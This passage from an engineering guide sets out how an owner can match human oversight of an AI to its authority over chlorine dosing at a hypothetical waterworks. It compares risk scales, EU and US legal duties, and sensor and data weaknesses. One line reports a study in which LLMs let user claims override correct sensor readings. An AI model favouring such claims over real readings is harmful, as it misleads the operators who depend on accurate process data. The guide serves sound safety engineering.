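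Suppose the waterworks has the separate device that cuts off the chlorine before the water reaches 4 mg/L. The AI isn't part of that device in any of the three variants, but bad doses could make the device act more often, whether they come through the operator, the controller or the pump. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, one example of level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, so all three variants belong at that level.

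An engineer could argue that the setpoint variant belongs at level D, because a range of 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L keeps the AI well away from the cut-off. The advice variant has no such limit, since an operator could enter a suggested value of 10 mg/L. This scheme could therefore treat an AI that changes setpoints by itself more leniently than one that only advises. That is reasonable for this plant, but most of the other scales suggest the reverse.

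The scheme offers little help to an owner choosing between advice and direct control. A Class III model at level C is classed as having no known adequate methods, whether it writes suggestions or controls the pump. This is reasonable, since the report is about safety functions rather than control in general.

This scheme is harder to apply at a waterworks than at a refinery, because chlorine dosing is part of making the product and also makes the water safe to drink. A refinery has a separate system to protect people. If the owner of a waterworks decides that the dosing loop is a safety function, the setpoint and pump variants move to A1 and the advice variant to A2. The owner therefore has to write down which functions protect people before using the scheme, and including the dosing loop seems safer if nothing else would catch an underdose.

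ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the TS 22440 series, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as covering AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope has not changed from the original. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on April 11, 2026, according to its project record, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI's catalogue lists the 2024 report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current. An owner who starts now can use that report but should check whether any of the new parts have been published.

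### The nuclear regulators' levels and chart

Nuclear regulators have paid more attention to who makes the decision. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023) presents five levels from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan. The commission calls them "notional", and they are a starting point for discussion rather than a set of rules.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
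|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People or conventional automation | Nothing |
| 1: Insight | People, with some help from a machine | Helps with optimisation, guidance or business processes that would not affect safety, security or control |
| 2: Collaboration | People, with recommendations from a machine | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, which a person vets and carries out |
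| 3: Operation | A machine, under human supervision | Makes decisions and conducts operations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine, without human intervention | Operates, controls and adapts by itself in ways that could affect safety, security or control |

Dennis distinguishes autonomy from automation, which follows rules people set in advance. The waterworks' ordinary chlorine controller is at level 0, even though no person approves its actions. At the higher levels, the machine also responds to situations nobody programmed it for.

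The advice variant is at level 2, because a wrong dose could affect safety and an operator vets each suggestion. The setpoint and pump variants are at level 3 if an operator supervises them, and at level 4 if nobody is watching at night. The 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L range does not affect the level.

Higher levels may call for more scrutiny, but Dennis lists other characteristics that also matter. They include the safety significance of the AI's use, whether outsiders can influence the AI, how well people understand its workings, how often the model changes and how much experience there is with similar uses. A frozen model that many plants have used for years would probably need less review than a new model at the same level that updates itself every night.

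The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators' paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024) combines autonomy with the significance of a failure in a chart with four regions.

| | People decide with the AI's help | The AI decides with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: people can verify the output before acting, and need a robust process for doing so | Region 4: people may not have time to verify the output, so the AI must work properly or more robust systems must contain its failure |
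| **Failure has little or no direct effect** | Region 1: the owner may have more flexibility | Region 2: people may have less time to respond to faults, and the owner has to maintain the model and control changes to it |

The advice variant is in region 3 of the chart, and the setpoint and pump variants are both in region 4. The description of region 4 helps distinguish these two. In the setpoint variant, a more robust system (the range check) contains the AI's failures under normal conditions, but nothing contains them in the pump variant, so safety there depends on the AI working properly.

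The paper could be read as allowing the range check to move the setpoint variant down to region 2, on the grounds that a failure of the AI would then have little effect. That reading would be risky for the waterworks, because the limits are safe only up to a certain flow. Lee and White also warn that an AI with no direct effect on safety can still have an indirect one, for instance by cutting back maintenance. It seems better to judge significance as though the safeguards were absent and then decide which safeguards the AI needs.

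The regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and they don't claim that the chart can quantify risk. They recommend using the simplest suitable technology, since engineers can analyse its failures more easily. An owner should therefore ask whether a conventional controller would do the job before working out how to supervise an AI. The regulators also say that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that an owner would find it very hard to justify using AI. They accept that in others the benefit to safety clearly outweighs the risk, such as when an AI removes workers from a hazardous process.

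### Advice for critical infrastructure

In their voluntary December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC give safety and delays in the AI's response as reasons for limiting active control without a human in the loop. Where an AI updates control logic, they suggest using thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to bring a person in. At the waterworks, for example, an operator might have to approve any change of more than 0.2 mg/L in an hour. This is more practical than approving every adjustment, and it focuses attention on the unusual ones.

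The agencies are firmer about language models, writing that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. An LLM can give a plausible but false answer, and developers usually build some randomness into its output, so the same readings could lead to different doses.

This clearly rules out an LLM that chooses the dose in the setpoint or pump variant. The advice variant is less clear because the operator formally makes the decision, but if the operator has stopped checking the suggestions, the LLM is in practice choosing the dose. It is safer to calculate the dose with a tested formula and use the LLM to explain the recent trend in chlorine readings.

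Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, go further into what the person should do. They describe four modes of oversight:

- With a human out of the loop, the AI acts without routine human involvement, within predefined safety limits. This suits actions that are too fast for people, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, provided that the system's design and safeguards assure safety.
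- A human on the loop watches the AI and can interrupt it or take over. This suits steady operation and predictive maintenance.
- A human in the loop has to approve an action before it happens. This suits decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring or reconfiguring a service.
- A human in command sets the goals, safety limits and rules for escalation. This suits crises and other unexpected events.

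These modes can operate together. In the setpoint variant, the engineer who chose the 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L range is in command, and the operator who watches the screen is on the loop. In the advice variant, the operator is in the loop. In the pump variant, a human is on the loop during the day, but possibly not at night.

For water systems, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a human on the loop for routine inspection and a human in the loop where a decision to intervene could affect safety or continuity of service. Their examples are robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams, so the recommendation doesn't fit chlorine dosing well. Taken literally, it would require an operator to approve every pump command, which a control loop may issue every few seconds. A person can realistically approve a new setpoint, or a new range of setpoints, and leave the commands to a conventional controller, but this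 would turn the pump variant into one of the other two.

The paper bases the modes on existing literature and argument, and reports no trials of them. Adding a person also may not always make a system safer. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who can't see black ice and takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously. An operator could make the same mistake by overriding an AI that has raised the chlorine for a good reason.

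### The waterworks on every scale

| Scale | Advice | Setpoint | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, at Catastrophic severity | Category 4, index 3 (category 3, index 2 on the stricter reading) | Category 2, index 1 | Category 1, index 1 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, if dosing is not a safety function | C | C, or arguably D | C |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, if dosing is a safety function | A2 | A1 | A1 |
| US nuclear levels | 2 | 3, or 4 if unsupervised | 3, or 4 if unsupervised |
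| Four-region chart | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| December 2025 guidance | Passive | Active | Active |
| Oversight modes | In the loop | On the loop, within limits set by a human in command | On the loop, or out of the loop |

Most of the scales clearly separate the advice variant from the other two. This makes sense if the operator checks each suggestion carefully, but much less sense if the operator enters suggestions without checking them.

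The authority record shows a very large difference between what the AI can do to the water in the setpoint and pump variants, but none of the published scales distinguishes the two as sharply at this severity. MIL-STD-882E puts them in different categories but requires the same work for both. The scales mostly cover who decides and whether something can intervene, and none measures how far the AI can move the process.

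Averaging the scales' results would be meaningless, and an owner who takes the most lenient one will choose too little oversight. Each scale is more useful for a separate part of the decision. MIL-STD-882E lists specific analyses and tests. TR 5469 is the one to consult if the AI is part of a protective system or could interfere with one. The nuclear levels show what changes when the night shift is no longer present. For the AI's physical reach, the owner has to go back to the authority record.

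### Oversight duties by authority and severity

The table below combines these sources with the authority record. It isn't a published standard, and nobody has tested it in a plant. It differs from the scales mainly by separating supervisory control with safe limits from supervisory control without them.

"Severe" harm means Catastrophic or Critical harm under MIL-STD-882E, and "lesser" harm means Marginal or Negligible. The owner should judge severity as though no operator or safeguard would catch the AI's mistake, because the first column already accounts for enforced limits. Limits are "safe" if the AI can't change them and every value they let it choose is acceptable. Legal duties may also apply.

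| Authority | Possible harm | Oversight duties | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Lesser | A person approves each action through the plant's usual process for changes. Engineers test the AI before use. | A person can reject a bad suggestion, and one that slips through does limited damage. |
| Advisory | Severe | As above, and a conventional check rejects dangerous values even after a person has approved them. Engineers analyse the AI's requirements and architecture and test it in depth. | Operators may pass on an error. Lee and White call for robust verification here, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on procedures alone. |
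| Supervisory, with safe limits | Lesser | A device outside the AI enforces the limits. An operator can take over. Engineers test both the AI and the limits. | The limits contain the AI's mistakes, so approving each change would add work and little safety. |
| Supervisory, with safe limits | Severe | As above, and engineers analyse the code that enforces the limits, define the conditions in which the limits are safe, and stop the AI outside them. Independent protection covers the remaining hazards. | Safety depends on the limits, which engineers can analyse much more fully than a learned model. The limits may still rest on a wrong assumption. |
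| Supervisory without safe limits, or direct | Lesser | An operator supervises, with alarms and enough time to step in. The plant can return to conventional control. | Mistakes reach the process, but the harm is limited if someone responds. |
| Supervisory without safe limits, or direct | Severe | The AI does not run in closed loop unless independent protection covers every severe hazard it can cause. Engineers do all the analysis they can and test in depth. A named senior person accepts the remaining risk in writing. | The code analysis at index 1 is probably impossible for a learned model, so something else has to contain its failures. |
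| Any authority over shutdown logic, shutdown thresholds or safety bypasses | Any | The owner removes it. | An AI that can weaken the protection can defeat the safeguard that the other rows depend on. |

In the severe rows, an LLM should not choose the action. It can still summarise records or explain a calculation, as long as someone checks the parts that affect a safety decision.

An AI that performs well in tests may still need the strictest row. If a pump AI runs in a simulator for a year without a dangerous error, that is good evidence about how it handles the simulated conditions, but not about how it would handle a sensor that fails in a way nobody simulated. A faulty sensor can cause equally serious errors in a conventional controller, so a plant with a potentially fatal hazard has reason to install independent protection even if it doesn't use AI.

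Based on the table, the owner can improve the advice variant with little extra work by applying the setpoint variant's range check to the values that operators enter from the AI's suggestions. An operator with a good reason to go outside the range could use a separate procedure that requires a second person.

In the setpoint variant, the range check needs the closest analysis. The AI may act only while the flow is at or below 1,600 cubic metres an hour, and a separate device must enforce that condition. The range is also valid only if the inlet reading is correct. If the sensor reads twice the true value, a setpoint of 0.8 mg/L puts only 0.4 mg/L in the water, and the product at normal flow falls to 12. The second sensor is there to detect this error.

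The pump variant should not run in closed loop until it has one device that cuts off the chlorine before the concentration reaches 4 mg/L and another that prevents underdosed water from leaving the tank. The second device could have its own sensor at the inlet and close the outlet before water that entered below 0.5 mg/L reaches it. At normal flow it would have 30 minutes to act. At higher flows it would have less time and would need a higher threshold, so it also has to measure the flow. If the owner doesn't want to pay for these devices, the simplest alternative is to put the conventional controller and its range check back between the AI and the pump.

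## Finding the legal duties that apply

The oversight table above and the scales behind it are advice unless a contract or a regulator makes one of them compulsory. The owner also has legal duties, which may be stricter or looser than good engineering would suggest. Few laws mention an AI's authority directly. Most depend on what the AI is for and what would happen if it failed, so the owner has to translate the authority record into legal categories.

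The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which is binding in every member state. It places duties on "providers", who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on "deployers", who use it. A waterworks that builds its own AI is both. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, and an AI can become high-risk by two routes:

- It is a safety component of a product that certain EU product laws cover, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an assessment by a third party.
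- It has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The Annex III route matters most to a waterworks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, so older summaries often give the wrong dates and the wrong definition of a safety component.

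### What counts as a safety component

Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if it has a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger either. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor can't avoid the definition just by calling a dosing AI an optimiser.

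The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a narrower view. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendment became law. It plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

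In the draft, an AI is a safety component of infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft's list of safety functions includes detecting dangerous situations and triggering a safe stop, but doesn't cover an AI that is dangerous only because it might fail. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's own definition. The physical integrity test also fits waterworks badly, since chlorine protects the people who drink the water, not the pipes. The Commission probably doesn't mean to exclude drinking water quality, because one of its examples of a high-risk system predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water.

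The draft also limits the infrastructure category to owners that a member state has formally identified as critical entities. A small waterworks without that status would fall outside the category, even if its AI could stop disinfection for a whole town. Vendors may not know which customers have the status, because it can be confidential. The European Commission replies that vendors can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that buyers can require this in a contract without revealing their status. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the result a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

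When lawmakers amended the Act, they were similarly worried that the old definition might make more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. They also thought that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies still lack some of the guidance they need to comply. BSA, a software industry group, pointed out in July that the draft guidance covers only classification, with more to follow.

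The draft gives independent protection more weight than MIL-STD-882E does. The Commission tells assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. It places an AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline outside the category, because the AI doesn't directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it.

### Which waterworks variants would be high-risk

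Suppose the invented waterworks is in the EU and its government has identified the owner as a critical entity. These are the likely answers under the amended Act:

| Variant | High-risk? | Could it use the exemption in Article 6(3)? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Uncertain, but safer to assume so | No, as long as it suggests a specific setpoint |
| Setpoint | Probably, although the range check gives the provider an argument | No |
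| Pump | Very likely | No |

A failure of the pump AI would clearly endanger health. The provider might argue that the separate devices against overdosing and underdosing would prevent the harm. But it has to classify the product before selling it, when it can't know what protection each customer has. The argument would be stronger if the provider's instructions made those devices a condition of use.

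The provider of the setpoint AI could point to the range check in the same way, but this is a good argument only if other safeguards cover high flow and a faulty sensor.

The advice variant is the hardest to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, excludes an AI that warns grid operators of possible outages, partly because it only adds to the operators' options and partly because a false warning wouldn't cause an outage. The page includes an AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, yet excludes a very similar detector whose findings an operator checks. It is hard to see a consistent rule in these examples. The reasoning about false warnings doesn't apply to the waterworks, because a mistaken suggestion of 0.3 mg/L would cause underdosing once an operator entered it.

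A system can be high-risk even if an operator must approve its actions. The European Commission states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, and that a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by adding a person. The nuclear regulators' levels, by contrast, depend largely on the person's role.

### Whether the advice variant could use the exemption

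Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have an Annex III use but don't materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions, and it must not profile people. The Commission's draft interprets the conditions narrowly.

| Condition | Does the advice variant meet it? |
|---|---|
| The AI performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents | No, because choosing a dose takes judgement |
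| It improves the result of a completed human activity | No, because the suggestion comes before the operator's decision |
| It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review | No, because it proposes a new dose |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | No, because it makes a specific recommendation |

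On the Commission's reading, the hourly suggestion would not meet even the last condition, which looks the most promising because the operator makes the final decision. The Commission says that an AI producing a specific recommendation plays a decisive role, and that only general or supplementary information counts as preparatory. An AI that retrieved the relevant operating procedure for the operator might qualify. So might one that compared setpoints operators had already entered with their past choices, flagged unusual ones and explained the discrepancy. In both cases, the owner would have to give up the hourly suggestion.

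Providers assess for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The July amendment kept the registration requirement but simplified it. If authorities find that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, they can order corrections and impose penalties.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks, the AI's level of autonomy and the context of use, and this requirement is the closest the Act comes to matching oversight to authority.

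The people in charge must be able to understand the AI's limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Article 14 mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is the main weakness of the advice variant. In the pump variant, a stop button that only switched off the dosing pump would probably not satisfy the article, because untreated water would keep flowing through the tank.

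Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Running a pump AI all night with nobody on duty would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

An owner can also take on the provider's duties by increasing an AI's authority. Suppose the waterworks buys an AI that isn't high-risk, then connects it to the pump, which makes it high-risk. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the waterworks becomes the provider. The original vendor normally has to cooperate, which includes sharing information about known failure modes. But this duty doesn't apply if the vendor clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The owner should check for such a clause before connecting the AI.

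### Which dates stand in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. The July amendment postponed them, so they don't yet apply to any of the waterworks variants. These are the dates now in binding law that matter most to plant owners:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers have duties concerning their staff's understanding of AI. Since July 2026 they must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee a particular level. |
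| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including those in water supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and the latest date for new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A vendor that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk AI system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private waterworks could therefore install a pump-control AI in 2029 that no vendor has assessed under the Act. A town that runs its own waterworks may count as a public authority, in which case the 2030 deadline would apply.

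Owners shouldn't treat these dates as a schedule for safety work, since the pump variant is just as dangerous before the law applies.

### Machinery that learns

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is also binding. It requires a third-party assessment for safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning and ensure safety functions, and for machines with such systems built in. "Self-evolving" clearly describes a model that keeps learning in service. Whether it describes a model frozen after training is less clear, so a manufacturer with a frozen model should ask an assessor before assuming that it is exempt.

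The regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. The part must be sold separately to perform a safety function, and its failure must endanger people. The machine must also be able to work without it or with ordinary parts in its place. An AI that drives the dosing pump in normal operation may not meet this definition, but a separately sold cut-off device that used self-evolving machine learning to decide when to stop the chlorine probably would. The manufacturer could avoid this question by using a fixed threshold, which would also be easier to test.

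The regulation also says that an autonomous machine's control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. An authority record would help a manufacturer show that it had met the first requirement.

Originally, AI in machinery would have had to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well. In July the European Union moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of those requirements don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to follow the regulation's existing rules on learning systems.

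### Nuclear plants, power grids and water in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so an owner's duties come mainly from the rules for each industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has examined its own rules most thoroughly. Starting in June 2023, it reviewed its binding regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply, to see whether they could accommodate AI. In October 2024 it published its conclusion that the framework was generally sufficient, though some areas might need clearer guidance.

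The Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis, found potential gaps in 71 guides, fewer than one in seven. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International lists eight kinds of potential gap.

| Gap | Problem |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The wording implies that a person does something an AI could do |
| Special computations | There is too little guidance on evaluating calculations made with AI |
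| Testing before and at start-up | AI may need additional tests, including tests of malfunctions and fail-safe design |
| Control room conditions | Guidance on air and radiation is meant to protect people, but an autonomous plant may only need to protect equipment |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | The wording implies that people do this work; more guides have this gap than any other |
| Safety-related software | Existing guidance is adequate but may need additions |
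| Radiation safety | Companies may want LLMs to do work that the rules reserve for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators should train on functions the AI performs, or whether the AI needs a switch for handing control back |

Most of the conflicts arise where the regulations state or imply that a person performs an action. But most of the regulations require only that someone or something completes the action, which allows for the use of AI. For calculations of emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of materials, however, the regulations call for models based on physics, which limits the use of models that have only learned patterns from data.

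The institute suggested writing new guides on issues common to many uses of AI, which it thought might be more practical than amending the existing ones. In November 2026 the NRC still described the assessment as a foundation for future work and possible updates to guidance. The NRC's account of how it is preparing for AI includes research, workshops and cooperation with other countries, but no new binding rule. In the EU, the Commission's draft leaves safety components in nuclear energy production out of the AI Act's infrastructure category, because other laws cover nuclear matters. AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could still fall within that category.

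Control rooms for the US power grid must follow reliability standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). These standards affect AI mostly through general duties, such as recording certain software changes. NERC also requires grid operators to staff real-time positions that matter to reliability with people it has certified. An AI can advise those people but can't fill their positions. Rules in this area may change quickly, so utilities should check for newer requirements before they give an AI authority over switching or generation.

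For a US waterworks, the most important binding rules concern water quality. Federal rules require plants that use surface water to achieve a minimum level of disinfection and limit chlorine to an annual average of 4 mg/L. These duties are the same whether an operator, a conventional controller or an AI chooses the dose. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is voluntary, and an owner who follows all of it may still break the law by sending out poorly disinfected water.

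## Asking what data the AI depends on

As Koelemij notes, an AI doesn't observe the plant directly. It works from a digital picture built from sensor readings, stored records and engineering settings, and a mistake in that picture can defeat even well-chosen limits. Before an AI gets any authority, the owner should therefore ask:

1. Which sensors does the AI read, and how would anyone know if one was wrong?
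2. How old are the values when it acts?
3. Did its training data cover start-up, faults and rare conditions?
4. Who can alter the data on the way?
5. Does the AI share a sensor with the protection meant to catch its errors?

Conventional controllers have most of the same weaknesses, so some of the best evidence comes from plants with no AI at all.

### Which sensors the AI reads

A biased sensor reads consistently too high or too low. Bias is hard to notice in a control loop, because the controller keeps adjusting the equipment until the reading matches the setpoint:

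true value = setpoint − sensor error

In *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer*, Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues (2026) simulated this for a device that makes hydrogen by passing a current through water. Thirty seconds into one run, they added a 2-ampere error to the current sensor. The controller kept the reading on target while the real current was wrong.

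Suppose the waterworks' chlorine analyser reads 0.5 mg/L too high. To save chlorine, the AI in the setpoint variant lowers the setpoint to 0.8 mg/L, which the range check accepts. The controller slows the pump until the analyser shows 0.8. The water then contains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 mg/L, and the product is 0.3 × 30 = 9.

| | On the screen | In the water | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 0.8 mg/L | Not applicable | 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L |
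| Concentration | 0.8 mg/L | 0.3 mg/L | 0.5 to 4 mg/L |
| Concentration × minutes | 24 | 9 | At least 15 |

Every value on the screen is within its limits. At the usual setpoint of 1.0 mg/L, the same bias would leave 0.5 mg/L in the water and a product of exactly 15, so the analyser could be wrong for months before a permitted change by the AI made the water unsafe. The other variants are no safer, because an operator would have little reason to question a suggestion of 0.8, and a pump AI that relied on this analyser would make the same mistake.

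A second, accurate analyser would read 0.3 mg/L while the first reads 0.8. The gap doesn't show which one is wrong, but it gives staff a reason to test a water sample by hand. If the second analyser is accurate to within 0.1, an alarm at any gap above 0.2 is tight enough. When the first reads 0.8 with no alarm, the second reads at least 0.6, so the water contains at least 0.5.

The second analyser should work differently from the first. *Method 334.0*, a procedure written for the US Environmental Protection Agency by Wendelken, Losh and Fair (2009), explains that changes in acidity, flow and temperature can affect analysers that measure an electric current, although most compensate for this. Analysers that use a colour-changing chemical have other weaknesses, such as interference from copper. Two different types are less likely to be wrong together, but ozone and other strong oxidising agents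 can interfere with every method of measuring free chlorine.

The plant can also check the analyser against the pump. At 1,000 cubic metres an hour, a concentration of 0.8 mg/L requires 800 grams of chlorine an hour, but in the example the pump delivers only 300. Ait Ziane and colleagues similarly estimated their sensor's error partly from the controller's own commands. In their simulation, this brought the real current back to its target.

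Some regulators already require manual checks. The checklist from Iowa DNR (2024), the state's environmental agency, calls for a weekly comparison with a hand-tested sample. The two readings must agree within 0.10 mg/L or 15%, whichever is larger, so the 0.5 error would fail easily. Pennsylvania DEP also requires a comparison at least every seven days. Weekly checks are good at finding slow changes, but if the analyser suddenly went wrong just after one, the waterworks could send out 168,000 cubic metres of water before the next. A continuous comparison is needed to catch sudden faults.

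*Glassford Service Reservoir Chlorine overdose*, a report by the Scottish drinking water regulator, DWQR, describes how a sudden fault caused a conventional controller to add too much chlorine to a water supply in October 2018. The chlorine sensor correctly read 0.7 mg/L, but a scaling error reduced its signal to the dosing controller to zero, so the controller ran the pump at its maximum permitted output. Low-chlorine alarms brought a worker to the site, who found that the signal was lost but didn't understand how this would affect dosing. He asked the control centre to suppress further alarms because another chlorine instrument was already awaiting repair. Extra chlorine entered the supply for about 18 hours, and Scottish Water calculated that the concentration may have reached 3.5 mg/L.

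A limit on the setpoint would not have prevented this, because the setpoint was correct. In the invented waterworks, a false zero reading could drive the pump to 10 mg/L even in the setpoint variant, so the plant also needs a limit on the pump, and its controller should treat a sudden zero as a fault.

Sensor errors don't always cause harm. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, simulated ventilation in 20 building zones for 30 days and compared an ordinary controller with one that knew the true carbon dioxide level. The two disagreed on 2.59% of decisions with normal sensor drift and 7.00% with eight times as much, yet air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. The drift could go in either direction and the results were averages, so some errors may have cancelled out, which would not happen with a steady bias in the only chlorine analyser. The experiment is still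 a good reason to calculate how a sensor error would affect the process before paying for better sensors.

The sensor also has to suit the conditions. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an industrial air-drying plant with an LLM assistant. The plant's operating rules give dew-point sensors priority over humidity sensors, which are unreliable below about 5% humidity, where the plant mostly runs. Some important conditions may have no sensor. WHO's *Measuring chlorine levels in water supplies* advises at least 30 minutes of chlorine contact at 18°C or above and longer in colder water, which an AI can't allow for without a temperature reading.

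If the AI is an LLM, engineers also need to check that it uses the readings it receives. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) found that correct numerical sensor data had almost no influence on the tested models' answers when it conflicted with what a user had told them. A simple test is to change one reading and see whether the AI's output changes as it should.

A good answer to the question about sensors lists each sensor's valid range, when it was last checked, and the independent measurement that would expose an error.

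### How old the values are

Data is stale if the process has changed since the sensor measured it. A frozen reading is especially dangerous because it looks like a steady process. Suppose the waterworks' reading freezes at 1.0 mg/L, equal to the setpoint. The controller makes no correction, so the pump keeps delivering 1,000 grams an hour. If the flow then rises to 1,600 cubic metres an hour, still within the AI's permitted conditions, the concentration falls to 1,000 ÷ 1,600 = 0.625 mg/L. The water now spends only 18.75 minutes in the tank, so the concentration multiplied by the contact time is about 11.7 mg·min/L.

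A similar incident happened in the Australian town of Eidsvold, according to *2017 – Eidsvold (Queensland) – Chlorine*, an entry in an online compilation. Staff isolated a chlorine analyser for maintenance and forgot to put it back online. The pump kept dosing to reach its setpoint, and chlorine in the network reached 8 mg/L. The council later installed another analyser.

How old a reading can be and still be usable depends on the process. In *Alpha* (2026), a robot arm controlled through an LLM picked up a block using readings half a second old. The block had moved 2.5 cm in that time, but the gripper could tolerate about 3.5 cm, and all 15 attempts succeeded. The position error was the same every time, so these successes are weaker evidence than 15 successes with different errors would be. The researchers had also set delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but their software stored only half a second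 of history. An engineer who tests an AI with delayed data should check the actual delay.

Gaps in the data can also make old readings look current. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) used a sample from a full-scale Danish treatment plant in which 42.6% of sensor values were missing. If software fills such gaps with the last known value, the AI may receive an old number with a new timestamp. Some models lose little accuracy during short gaps. In *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026), a short outage of one sensor raised the model's prediction errors by at most about 2%, while the longest outage of several sensors raised them by up to 9.6%.

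The vendor should be able to state a maximum age for each sensor reading, measured from when the sensor took it, and what the AI does when a reading is older. Engineers can then disconnect a sensor on a test system and check whether the AI responds as the vendor said. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that cloud connections can add delay, which matters most when the AI takes part in control.

### What the training data covered

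ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that a model will be wrong if its training data misses important cases. More data may not help, because a growing mass of ordinary readings can make the model overlook rare but critical conditions. "Three years of data" is therefore a poor answer from a vendor. At one reading a minute, three years gives almost 1.6 million readings, but only six start-ups if the plant restarts twice a year. It is more useful to know how many start-ups, sensor failures, power cuts and sudden changes in the water the data includes, and which of them the vendor simulated.

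Model drift is a loss of accuracy as the plant departs from the conditions in the training data. Sensor drift is a change in the instrument, which can happen even when the plant stays the same. Suppose the pump AI has learned which pump speed gives 1.0 mg/L, and a supplier then delivers chlorine solution at 40% of its usual strength. The same speed now gives 0.4 mg/L and a product of 12. In the setpoint variant, the conventional controller would speed up the pump until the analyser showed the right value, and it would need no earlier data on weak solution to do so.

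An incident at Strathyre in Scotland in 2023 shows how useful this feedback is. The water suddenly began to use up more chlorine, but staff had left the dosing on manual after fixing an earlier problem, so the dose could not increase automatically. DWQR concluded that some partially disinfected water had entered the supply.

An AI that keeps learning in service can also learn from misleading data. In a home trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the AI read the temperature of air returning to the heating and cooling system, while the thermostat used its own sensor. The thermostat often stopped the system earlier than the AI expected, which gave the AI a biased record of the effects of its actions. The researchers had accepted the sensor mismatch to get more detailed temperature data.

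### Who can alter the data on the way

A reading may pass through a signal converter, a controller, the historian and a vendor's cloud service before it reaches the AI. The owner should know who can change the reading at each step and how staff would notice a change. Glassford showed that this matters even if nobody intends harm.

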